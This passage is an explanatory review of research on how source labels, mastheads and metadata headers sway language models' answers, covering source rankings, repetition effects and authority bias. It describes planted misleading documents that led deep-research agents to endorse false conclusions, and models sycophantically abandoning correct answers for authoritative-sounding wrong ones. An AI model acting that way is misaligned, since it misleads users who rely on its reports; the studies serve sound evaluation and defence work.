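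A document dated 2024 can easily discuss 2014, since people write history and websites reprint old articles. But if a document dated 2014 reports a real event from 2018, either the date is wrong or the text has been edited since. For an ideal predictor, one clear anachronism of this kind could therefore outweigh a fairly reliable date, while a page of old facts might barely count against it.

This matters for Hubinger and colleagues' plan to request research from a post dated years ahead. Such a prompt contains no anachronism, but it will cite only work that exists today. Each missing mention of something newer that a future author would probably have included is weak evidence against the date, and this evidence adds up over a long prompt. Even a model that treated the date as real would have no record of those years, so it could fail from lack of knowledge, just as the 1750-strength chess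 player failed under Carlsen's name.

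## How much does a source label decide between two equally plausible claims?

When two claims are equally plausible, language models tend to choose the one with the more official source, but repeating the other claim once can reverse that choice. This evidence comes from models given source labels in prompts, not from models pretrained with headers. The experiments hold the content equal and change only the label, which is rare in tests of style and skill.

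### Two birth dates for Sarah Kim

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight chat models pairs of tables about fictional entities such as people, buildings and products. The tables in each pair differed in only one detail. In one pair, both tables described Sarah Kim, an Evendese small business owner, but one gave her birth date as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The model had to choose a date.

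Sarah Kim doesn't exist, so no model has prior knowledge that favours either date, and the table format removes differences in writing style. Schuster and colleagues made 7,440 such pairs from 373 entities. Without source labels, the models chose the altered value 48.7 to 53.6% of the time, so the two values were about equally plausible to them.

The researchers then named a source above each table. The sources were government offices ("Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"), local newspapers, private individuals ("Matthew Chen") and social media users ("@GrantedMortal7505"). The researchers invented these too, so that no real newspaper's politics or reputation could affect the result. Many models favour whichever table comes first, or whichever comes second, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

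### How to measure a label's pull

Schuster and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer letters A and B, rescaled to add up to one. Their measure, source preference (SP), is the change in an answer's probability when the sources are added:

SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model without source labels gives A a probability of 42% and B a probability of 28%. Rescaled so that the two sum to 100%, A has 60%. When the civil registry is named above table A and a social media user above table B, A's share rises to 80%. The source preference is the difference, 20 percentage points in favour of the registry. Averaging this difference over all pairs and both orders gives the model's preference for governments over social media users.

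Subtracting the unlabeled answer removes only part of the effect of position. In this example, the labels raise the odds from 1.5 to 4, an increase of 0.98 nats in log-odds. If the model had started at 95% for A because it strongly favours the first table, the same increase would have raised A by only 3 points, to 98%. A strong position bias can therefore make a label look weak. Models with more position bias tended to show weaker source preferences (a correlation of −0.4), and Schuster and colleagues consider their estimates conservative for this reason.

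### Government first, then newspapers, then individuals

All 13 models favoured a claim with a source over one marked "No source available". When both claims had sources, 11 of the 13 ranked governments and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. The combined ranking put governments first, newspapers second and both kinds of individual last. This order stayed the same when the researchers replaced the answer letters with numbers, reworded the instruction or drew less attention to the sources.

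A model can rank sources consistently even when the differences between them are small. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, a government label gave a claim a 29.6-point advantage over a claim with no source, but only a 3.4-point advantage over one from a social media user. Having any source apparently affected this model's choices more than which source it was. The phrase "No source available" may explain part of the 29.6-point advantage, since it reads like a warning. Without that phrase, the models' preference for claims with sources was weaker, and naming an individual as the source helped in some models but not in others.

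All the models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and social media users with more followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabeled the circulation figure as an article ID, so large numbers alone don't explain it.

Personal characteristics had only weak effects. Most models slightly favoured academic titles, women, older people, and newspapers from the same place as the person or thing in question. The effect of a username's style varied by model. The preference for women differs from the human studies the paper cites, in which people found men more credible.

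Following the more official source isn't necessarily a bias. When the content is equal, the labels are the only evidence, and an ideal reader would use them. Suppose civil registries are right 95% of the time and social media users 80%. The odds for the registry's date are then

(0.95 / 0.05) ÷ (0.80 / 0.20) = 4.75 to 1,

or 83%. But invented sources have no track record, so the experiment can't show whether a model's preference is too strong or too weak.

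An ideal reader with no source information would decline to choose between two equally plausible claims. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely used it, even without source labels. OLMo-2-32B gave it 0.2%. Qwen2.5-32B gave it the most, 59.4%, but this fell to 45.8% when sources were added. Two other Qwen models became about 10 percentage points more likely to abstain when they had sources. Adding the option did not change how 11 of the 13 models ranked the four types of source.

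### Asking a model whom it trusts

A simpler test is to ask the model directly which source is more credible, without showing it any tables. Schuster and colleagues did this with each of the 13 models for 15 contrasts between sources, such as a newspaper against a private individual. In 139 of the 195 cases, the model's stated preference agreed with its choices between tables and was significantly stronger. In 38 cases, the two preferences were opposite, and both were statistically significant.

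The reversals came mostly from models that had been outliers. For example, only Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured claims from younger people over claims from older people, but both named older people as more credible when asked. The models also agreed with each other more in their stated rankings than in their choices. They may all have learned the conventional answer to a question about credibility without necessarily learning to use credibility when choosing between claims.

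### Repetition counts for more than a second witness

Schuster and colleagues then strengthened the social media claim against a single government table in three ways. The results table shows how far each change moved the average source preference and which claim the models favoured afterwards.

| Support for the social media claim | Shift in source preference | Claim favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users named above one table | 6.17 points | Government |
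| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.04 points | Social media |
| Two users, with one table each | 33.90 points | Social media |

The second row shows the effect of repetition without a majority, because the repeated table adds no new source. Repeating the table still moved the models about five times as far as naming a second user did. In the third row, the claim has both a second user and a second copy, and the shift is only about 4 points larger than with the copy alone.

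An ideal reader would do nearly the opposite. With the invented reliabilities above, a second copy from the same user should leave the probability that the registry is right at 83%. A second, independent user should lower it to 54%, or odds of 19 to 16, if only the two dates are possible. The models may have had some reason to discount a single table attributed to two users, since two people sharing one report aren't independent sources. But that can't justify the effect of showing one person's table twice.

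This resembles the over-counting of dependent tokens in the ideal predictor's sum. It matters for headers because a header usually appears once, while the document can restate a claim many times.

Two copies of a table without a source mostly beat one table with a source, reversing the earlier preference for the sourced table. Repetition had a stronger effect when neither claim had a source, so the label still had some influence.

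The researchers also told the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition. This restored some of the original preference, but usually not enough to bring back the original ranking, except in the largest Llama model. Fine-tuning worked better than instructions in the one small model they tried it on.

### Real names bring more knowledge with them

Invented sources show how models treat types of source, but a real name also carries information about expertise. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of texts with the same meaning and labelled them with the names of real newspapers, journals or shops. The models' preferences depended strongly on the topic. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* over other venues 96% of the time for health papers but 19% of the time for computer vision papers.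 They chose the retailer Best Buy in 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries.

This is sensible, since a medical journal is good evidence about medicine but poor evidence about image recognition. A single ranking such as "government, newspaper, individual" would not account for how a source's reliability varies by topic.

Other results were harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its social media handle, @apfactcheck, presumably because the model had not learned that both belong to the same organisation. When Khan and colleagues replaced names with follower counts, some models favoured sources with more followers and others favoured sources with fewer, whereas Schuster and colleagues found a uniform preference for popularity. Models also responded differently depending on whether a source's age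 was given in years or as a founding year.

More recent models still respond to labels when they search for products, hotels or papers. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) paired search results that met the same requirements, one from a site the model tended to prefer and one from a site it tended to avoid. It then swapped the sites shown with the results and left the titles and descriptions unchanged. The table gives the share of choices that went to the preferred site's label minus the share for the other label, in percentage points.

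| Model | Shopping | Hotels | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.7 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 19.2 | 24.1 | 18.6 |

If the label had no effect, the difference would be zero. A difference of 64.7 means Llama 4 Maverick chose the preferred label about 82% of the time. All 12 models in the study favoured the preferred label in every category, although a few of the hotel results were too small to be statistically reliable.

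One reason is that models can use a shop's name to fill in missing facts. When a shopper asked for a certain price and the description gave none, models sometimes justified their choice by writing that the preferred shop usually has low prices. When Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both descriptions, all five models they tested chose the preferred shop less often. Tulu-3-8B's rate fell from 87.6% to 59.3%, but Qwen3.5-27B's fell only from 96.4% to 93.6%. Missing prices therefore explain much of the label's effect in Tulu-3-8B and hardly any in Qwen3.5-27B.

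Telling the models that the shop had no relation to the price had almost no effect, but telling them that the other shop was usually cheap lowered the preferred shop's share by 7 to 23 points. The models evidently used new information about the shops more readily than they followed the instruction to disregard them.

### One text, several possible authors

Choosing between two labeled claims differs from reading one document under one header. A test closer to the single-document case keeps the text fixed and changes only its stated author. Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position, Not Provenance* with two medical models that answer questions about scans.

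Each medical model first explained its reading of a scan. Another model then changed one clinical detail in the explanation, for example from an enlarged heart to a normal one, so that it implied a different answer. The medical model received the scan again with the altered text under one of four labels. The table shows how often its answer changed.

| Label above the altered text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
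|---|---|---|
| "Your own earlier finding" | 18.4% | 45.9% |
| "Evidence" | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| "A senior radiologist's note" | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| "A medical student's note" | 25.3% | 42.5% |

The spread between the most and least effective labels was 19.7 points for LLaVA-Med and 4.4 points for MedGemma. MedGemma followed the senior radiologist slightly more often than the student, while LLaVA-Med showed no reliable difference. Bhowal and colleagues attribute LLaVA-Med's entire spread to the label that named the model itself. But LLaVA-Med also followed claims with either human label 11 to 13 points less often than claims labeled only "Evidence", so naming any author seems to have mattered.

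Placement had a larger effect than any label. LLaVA-Med adopted the implied answer in 73.5% of cases when the researchers inserted the altered text as if the model had just written it, but in only 16.0% when they put the same text under "Your own earlier finding". A model that continues text may use words in its own reasoning as steps toward the answer, but treat a labeled passage as one more claim to compare with the scan. Both models are small by current standards, and both could see an image that often contradicted the text, so the label wasn't their only evidence.

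*Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), a peer-reviewed study in *Science Advances*, tested opinions instead of facts. Four models rated how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model rated every statement with no author given and under nine labels, including "a person", "a person from China" and the names of AI models.

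Without labels, average agreement was above 90% for nearly every combination of models. The label "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models, most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. Its average agreement fell by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics, where Grok 2's fell by 14 points and o3-mini's by less than 3.

The models may be judging whether a statement fits its stated author. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the stated author was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a call for universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the stated author was American, because the proposal didn't match the American system.

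In these examples the label conflicts with the content, because the stated authors are less likely to make these statements. An ideal reader might doubt the label or conclude that the author holds an unusual view for their country, but neither conclusion makes the argument worse. The models counted the mismatch against the text, as if they had been asked whether the statement suited its author. The examples are much more extreme than the averages, so most statements can't have produced reversals like these.

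Labels also affect judgments of writing. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 13 models to choose between passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, and GPT-4's versions in the same styles. The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with the labels swapped. Swapping the true labels raised that share by 34.3 points, 2.5 times the 13.7-point difference among human readers. Plain labels such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had a similar effect, so Queneau's fame doesn't explain the effect.

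Telling models that a text is their own can make them rate it higher, although it made LLaVA-Med distrust the text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rated sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. The label "your own selection" raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with "another language model", while the true author made no significant difference. With research proposals, the same kind of label raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility. A label's effect therefore depends on both whom it names and what the model is judging.

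### A tie gives the label no opponent

When two claims are equally plausible, the content contributes nothing to the log-odds, so the label's effect is easy to measure and even a weak label can decide the answer. For example, a label worth 1 nat gives its claim a probability of 73% when the claims are equally plausible, but only 12% when the content favours the other claim by 3 nats.

That calculation assumes the label has the same influence when the content conflicts with it, which a test with equally plausible claims can't check. A model might ignore the label once it has a passage to evaluate, or it might read the passage more charitably because of the label. Schuster and colleagues also deliberately removed differences in style and prior knowledge, so their ranking doesn't show whether a government label could make a model accept a false claim about the moon landing, or believe that the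 Sydney rant came from Wikipedia.

Song and colleagues compared slightly unequal search results, where one met one fewer requirement than the other. When the model selected only one of the two, it typically chose the worse result 68% of the time if that result came from a preferred site and the better one came from an avoided site. The figure was 2% when the sites were reversed and 19% when both sites were neutral. The researchers didn't swap the labels in this comparison, so differences in how the sites describe their products could account for some of the gap.

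## What happens when a trusted label sits on a weak or false claim?

A trusted label can make a model rate a badly sourced article as credible, and it makes models more likely to adopt a false answer. But models also adopt many false claims under unimpressive labels, so the label explains only some of these errors. The label has to outweigh poor sourcing or the model's own knowledge in these tests, unlike in those with equally plausible claims. The evidence is again indirect for models pretrained with headers.

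### A trusted masthead above anonymous sources

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, combined good and bad labels with good and bad content. They tested vision-language models, which read images as well as text, on screenshots of news articles under eight real mastheads. Four belonged to outlets with a strong reputation, such as the *New York Times* and Reuters, and four to tabloids such as the *Sun* and the *National Enquirer*. Each article had two versions of similar length that reported the same facts. One version named its sources and cited public records, while the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational wording.

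The model had to answer yes or no to whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source". The table gives the log-odds of "yes" for the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Masthead | Well-sourced article | Badly sourced article |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted outlet | +4.87 | +1.58 |
| Tabloid | −1.00 | −4.21 |

If "yes" and "no" are the only options, +1.58 corresponds to a probability of 83% and −1.00 to 27%. So the model accepted the badly sourced article under a trusted masthead and rejected the well-sourced one under a tabloid's.

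Liao and Cao summarise such results with a Source-Override Index:

SOI = |effect of the label| / |effect of the content|

Switching from a tabloid to a trusted masthead raised the log-odds by 5.83 on average, and switching from bad to good sourcing raised them by 3.25. The index, which is the ratio of these two effects, is 1.79, so the label mattered more than the content.

Good sourcing helped by about the same amount under both kinds of masthead (3.29 and 3.21). The effects of label and sourcing added together, as they do in the ideal predictor's sum, and the label outweighed the sourcing because its term was larger. The model could also detect the sourcing. When Liao and Cao asked whether the article cited specific named sources, the model's answer depended on the content and hardly at all on the masthead.

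The main question is about the news source rather than the article, though, which favours the label. Someone who knows the *New York Times* could reasonably answer "yes" after reading one poor article in it. When Liao and Cao told the model to weigh only the evidence and ignore the outlet, the index fell from 1.79 to 0.05. Similar instructions had much less effect in the tests on shopping results and repeated tables. The instruction may have worked so well here because it effectively turned a question about the outlet into one about the article.

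### Which labels outweigh the sourcing?

Liao and Cao repeated the test with seven models and four other cues. The cues were a web address in the browser bar (nytimes.com or infowars.com, a conspiracy site), a page layout (newspaper or social media), a byline (the investigative journalist Bob Woodward or "a contributor"), and a source quoted in the text (an expert or an anonymous person). The table gives the index for each.

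| Model | Masthead | Web address | Layout | Byline | Quoted expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.44 | 1.93 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.79 | 1.49 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| InternVL3-2B | 1.27 | 0.24 | 1.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1.64 | 1.33 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| InternVL3-14B | 1.34 | 3.13 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
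| SmolVLM-2B | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

The masthead outweighed the sourcing in five models, and the web address outweighed it in four. The address is the closest of these cues to a pretraining header. Its index rose steeply with model size in the InternVL family but not in the Qwen models.

In most models, no byline or quoted expert came close to outweighing the sourcing, and Liao and Cao conclude that the models defer specifically to outlets. But the outlet test used a stronger contrast than the byline test, because Infowars has a terrible reputation and an unnamed contributor has none. A fairer test of bylines would compare Woodward with a journalist known for inventing stories.

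### False conclusions in research reports

Liao and Cao's bad articles were poorly supported but not false. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested false conclusions on deep-research agents, which search for documents over many steps and then write a report. The researchers gave the agents 100 tasks and added misleading documents to the material the agents could find, without publishing anything on the real web. They measured the false-conclusion adoption rate, which is the share of finished reports that endorse the false conclusion rather than only mention or refute it.

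The rate was 0% without misleading documents and 54.7% with a single one, averaged over two open-source agents that each ran on three language models. Zhu and colleagues then varied the authority of the institution named as the source, always using the format of a research paper. Separately, they varied the format, always naming a high-authority institution.

| Misleading documents | Open-source agents | Gemini Deep Research |
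|---|---|---|
| High authority, research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium authority, research paper | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low authority, research paper | 46.2% | 8% |
| High authority, blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| High authority, news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| High authority, social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

In the open-source agents, the content accounted for most of the effect. Papers from low-authority institutions raised the rate from zero to 46.2%, and a high-authority name added only 14.8 points. In Google's Gemini Deep Research, the name accounted for most of the effect, since the low-authority papers had little. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Gemini received the documents as local files rather than as search results, and it may treat supplied files differently.

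Format had a larger effect than authority in the open-source agents, with a gap of 23.5 points between papers and posts. Credibility doesn't fully explain the ranking, since blogs did better than news articles. Zhu and colleagues had each document written separately for its institution and format, so some of the differences may come from the text itself.

The agents adopted the false conclusion less often when they had time to find other evidence. The average adoption rate was 40.5% when the documents arrived at the start and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Further searching presumably turned up sources that contradicted the false conclusion or pushed it out of the agent's notes.

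### Relevance can matter more than references

An older study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), found that signs of credibility hardly affected which answer a model gave. It tested models from 2023 on pairs of real web paragraphs that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. It measured each paragraph's win-rate, the share of pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer.

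Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral left a paragraph's win-rate about the same or lowered it, compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Making the paragraph more relevant to the question raised its win-rate substantially, and adding a line at the top stating that the text was about the question was enough to do this. That line, in effect a topic header, made the paragraph more convincing without adding evidence.

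The study doesn't show that source labels are weak, because Wan and colleagues left web addresses and publication dates out of the prompts and told the models to use only the information in the paragraphs. Their edits added a few signs of credibility to an existing text, whereas Zhu and colleagues used whole documents in the style of a paper from a named institution. In the later study, the low-authority papers may have done so well partly because they were written to answer the agent's exact question, which made them highly relevant whoever signed them.

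### When the model already knows the answer

Many models give up a correct answer when a supposedly reliable source contradicts it. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), seven of eight models changed 45 to 88% of their previously correct trivia answers when shown a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". The more authoritative the source sounded, the more often the models complied.

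*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found the same gradient on mathematics, law and medical questions, with endorsers ranging from students to professors or qualified physicians. Wrong endorsements from experts misled the models more often and made them more confident in the error. Models that reason step by step were about as susceptible as the others.

A citation can make a model more likely to produce false output even if it has nothing to do with the claim. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, FalseCite, that attached invented citations to false claims in 82,000 prompts. The citations consistently increased false output, and random citations had the largest effect in the smaller models.

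Newer models differ greatly in how easily they change their answers. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four recent models on multiple-choice questions with an answer suggested by the user or by a credible source, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the credible source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%, so the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of label.

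A low rate isn't necessarily better. In half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, and Opus often rejected those corrections too. In a separate test, every suggestion was wrong and came from a source with a stated track record. The models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose, as an ideal reader would.

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, report much more resistance to clearly false claims. Four models rated 12 health claims on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and each model then wrote a counter-claim to its own view. The researchers attributed the counter-claim to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. They also backed it with one of four levels of evidence, from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. Their measure is

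trust elasticity = shift toward the counter-claim / (authority level × evidence level)

with both levels running from 1 to 4. On clearly false claims, the models averaged between 0.02 and 0.26, which the paper describes as immunity.

That description is too strong for Llama-3.3-70B, because the division makes shifts look small. A model that moved by one point in all 16 combinations of authority and evidence would average only 0.27, so Llama's 0.26 is equivalent to a one-point shift in nearly every combination. Still, neither Llama nor Grok-3, the two models that moved most on these claims, reversed its position. All four models moved further on claims that overstated a real effect or put a reasonable point too absolutely. When the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source alone produced a larger shift.

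Familiarity with the subject offers some protection. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, put statements such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" before questions to the Pythia models, a family of older text predictors. They defined the persuasion score of a statement c for a question q as

ψ(c, q) = Σ_a p(a | c, q) · ln [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

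where a runs over the possible answers. The score is zero if the statement changes nothing and rises as it changes the model's answer probabilities more, in whatever direction. Averaging it over many statements gives the question's susceptibility score.

Prior knowledge often made the 6.9-billion-parameter model harder to sway, but far from always. The model was significantly less susceptible on questions about real people and places than on questions about invented ones for 73 of 122 types of open question and 61 of 122 types of yes-or-no question. On open questions, a statement's relevance again had the largest effect, and adding "Definitely" rarely made it more persuasive.

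### How much of its own answer does a model keep?

Kawada and Kellis measured separately how much a model keeps of its original view and how hard a message pushes it toward a new answer. Suppose a message e proposes the answer v, and y is an alternative. Their evidence-integration law is

ln [P(v | e) / P(y | e)] = (1 + a) · ln [P(v) / P(y)] + evidence tilt

The factor 1 + a is the weight on the model's prior log-odds, and the tilt is the shift caused by the message. Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1, because new evidence is no reason to discount old evidence. Kawada and Kellis had nine models score possible answers to arithmetic problems before and after a message proposed one of them. The weights were between 0.20 and 0.65, so every model gave its prior less weight than Bayes' rule requires.

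Suppose a model gives Sydney one-hundredth the probability of Canberra before it reads the well-written paragraph that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. The prior log-odds are ln(1/100) = −4.6. If the model weights the prior correctly, the paragraph and its label need a combined tilt above 4.6 to change the answer. If it weights the prior by 0.4, the log-odds shrink to −1.84, and a tilt above 1.84 is enough.

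| Weight on the prior | Tilt needed to overturn odds of 100 to 1 | The same tilt as a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayes) | 4.6 | 100 |
| 0.65 | 3.0 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 1.84 | 6.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 2.5 |

The measured tilts ranged from 7 to 36 nats, enough to change the answer in every row. A large tilt can be correct. For a calculator that is right 99% of the time, the correct tilt can be 11.5 nats, the same as for the Wikipedia header when wrong addresses were scattered over 1,000 sites. A Bayesian would still reject the calculator's answer if the prior odds against it were worse than about 100,000 to 1. If the prior had a weight of only 0.4, those odds would have to be worse than about 3 trillion to 1. This discount on the prior matters most for claims that a model has excellent reason to reject.

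The source label affects both parts of the formula. When the answer came from a tool rather than a user, the models were more likely to adopt it, and their prior estimate counted for less. The weight on that estimate ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 for a user's message and from 0.00 to 0.44 for a tool's output, and it was lower for the tool in every model. In Gemma-4-E4B it fell from 0.60 to zero, so the odds after the message no longer depended on how implausible the proposed answer had seemed before it.

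Citing a tool can sway a model even if the tool isn't real. All nine models adopted wrong answers more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of 17.6 percentage points. Shapira and colleagues found that a user's report of what a lookup tool had returned moved most of the newer models they tested nearly as much as output from the tool itself, even though anyone can write such a report.

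A model is especially likely to accept a false claim that matches a mistake it already tends to make. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 6.4% for similar wrong answers. In the formula, the common mistake starts with higher prior odds, so the same tilt leaves it with a higher probability of being accepted.

Schuster and colleagues found that showing a claim twice could reverse a model's choice between two birth dates. In the arithmetic task, however, Kawada and Kellis found that most models largely discounted an identical second message. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model can work out an arithmetic answer itself but has only the tables as evidence for Sarah Kim's birth date.

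The law is also only an approximation. Across 51 combinations of models and subjects outside arithmetic, including word problems, logic and physics, the weight varied from 0.13 to 0.69. Some of the push toward the proposed answer also went to other answers. No one has measured these weights for a passage under a pretraining header, so the Sydney figures are only an illustration.

### Models use answers that they reject when checking

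A model can recognise that a claim is false and still use it. Kawada and Kellis gave 12 models logic puzzles in which each variable must be set to true or false so that all the conditions on a list hold. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. When the models were asked to solve a puzzle and a user or tool proposed a wrong solution, they adopted it 93 to 100% of the time.

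In a separate task, the models checked the same wrong solutions and could write out their working. Eleven of the 12 rejected at least 90% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. Yet when solving the problems, the models adopted 93 to 100% of the solutions they had rejected. Qwen3-32B rejected every wrong solution when checking but adopted all of them when solving. Asking a model whether a Wikipedia header fits the Sydney post could therefore be a poor way to predict how it would continue the post.

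Some of this gap comes from the models' limited ability and from differences between the tasks. A model that can't solve the puzzle has no better answer to give, and the weakest solver solved only 2.6% of the puzzles unaided. The checking task also encouraged the models to write out their working. When they had to give a one-word verdict on a whole solution, ten of the 12 did no better than chance, so a model that answers immediately may not have noticed the error.

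More working might therefore help, but most models wrote little. On physics and biology problems, ten of the 12 typically wrote at most 33 tokens of working, although they could have written 4,096. Gemma-4-31B, the exception, adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to answer briefly. When it could write more, it adopted 45% in the third of its responses with the least working and 21% in the third with the most. The model chose how much to write, so the length may partly reflect which problems it found easier to check.

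The information can also be present in a model without affecting its answer. Kawada and Kellis trained probes to detect whether a wrong answer had the correct last digit, a quick check that catches many errors. The probes were right 84% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 75% for Gemma-4-E4B. But when the researchers changed the activations along the direction carrying this information, only Gemma's answers changed. Similarly, a probe that detects a conflict between header and content would not prove that the model uses that information.

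The research agents had the same problem in a more realistic setting. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search access had all classed as misleading, yet agents running on three of those models adopted the false conclusions. The agents had to notice the misleading documents in the middle of a long task, without being asked whether a particular one was true.

Extra checking helped, but not reliably. In one of the agents, the adoption rate with no defence was 60–76%, depending on the language model. An instruction to verify evidence lowered it to 37–57%, and a separate check of the finished report lowered it to 20–58%. With both defences it was 15–62%, and for one model the combination was worse than either defence alone. The report check searched the same collection as the original agent, so it could find the misleading documents again and accept them as support.

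## Can training settle which signal a model trusts?

Training can greatly change which signal a model relies on. Models have come to learn more from one invented source than from another because the first agreed with the rest of their training data, and one model learned to act on most false facts that appeared in a metadata tag. But training can't make a typed header trustworthy, because the model receives the same characters whoever typed them.

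### Tags that changed what a model learned

A header can matter before anyone writes a prompt, by changing how much a model learns from the document below it. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned the model in two stages:

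1. The model first saw definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a random tag and "xyz" is the alias. Separate documents gave questions and answers about the same aliases, for example that xyz was a queen. Definitions under one tag always agreed with these answers, and definitions under a second tag never did.
2. The model then saw only definitions of new aliases, some under each tag. No questions or answers showed which ones to believe.

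The model's answers about the new aliases followed the definitions under the reliable tag more often. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs. The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the tag must have changed how much the model used a definition when answering other questions.

Each training step shifts a model's weights in some direction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the shifts from a reliable-tag definition and from its matching questions and answers were more closely aligned, so learning the definition also helped with the questions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) gives a higher-level explanation, that the model infers how reliable each source is. But the model probably didn't look up the source when answering, because the tag that had introduced an alias couldn't be identified with a probe of the model's activations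 at that point.

On direct questions such as "What is the name of xyz?", however, the model did better with definitions under a tag it had never seen than with those under the reliable tag. The first stage may therefore have taught it to discount the bad source more than to favour the good one. The researchers couldn't explain the result, which reversed when they trained on both stages' data together.

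Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how a tag affects the number of facts a model can store. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented biographies. One eighth of the text covered people whose facts each appeared 100 times. The rest was "junk" about people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so few of them appeared twice. The junk reduced the useful information stored per parameter by up to a factor of 20. Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography limited the reduction to a factor of two.

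Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, and note that the model didn't need to be told which documents were worth learning. In this experiment, documents were worth learning because their content was repeated, not because it was true. Both kinds of biography came from the same kind of random generator, so the text didn't indicate which kind it was and couldn't conflict with the token.

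Both experiments used small models and artificial data. A later one tested writing styles associated with different sources. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people, which gave conflicting facts in different styles. The model favoured facts from newspaper-style text over those from social-media-style text in 60.7% of comparisons, and facts from correctly spelled text over those from poorly spelled text in 59.5%. The Sydney post would therefore start at a disadvantage as training data, whatever its header.

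They then tested whether a source's name could gain a similar advantage. Each biography began with "According to" and an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some people, additional documents mostly supported one group's version. For others, there was only one document from each group, and the two conflicted. The model favoured the group that had more support elsewhere, and had almost no preference when the support was even. The same approach could cancel or reverse the model's existing preferences.

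A source seems to gain influence by agreeing with the rest of the data, which makes sense only if the rest of the data is mostly right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could make bad sources look consistent.

### Leaving some headers out

Developers who want a model to rely less on headers could drop them from some documents. By the log-odds calculation, this shouldn't make the remaining headers any less convincing. Suppose, as before, that 99% of Wikipedia articles and 1% of forum posts carry the Wikipedia line, and the developer deletes one header in ten at random. The ratio between the two sources is then

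(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.01) = 99,

exactly what it was before. The header is still worth 4.6 nats.

Header dropout could still help indirectly, because it gives the model practice at recognising a source from the text. The pretraining studies that left some headers blank, or finished with a cooldown, tested parts of this idea. Their results on recognition conflict, and none then tested the model on a document with a wrong header.

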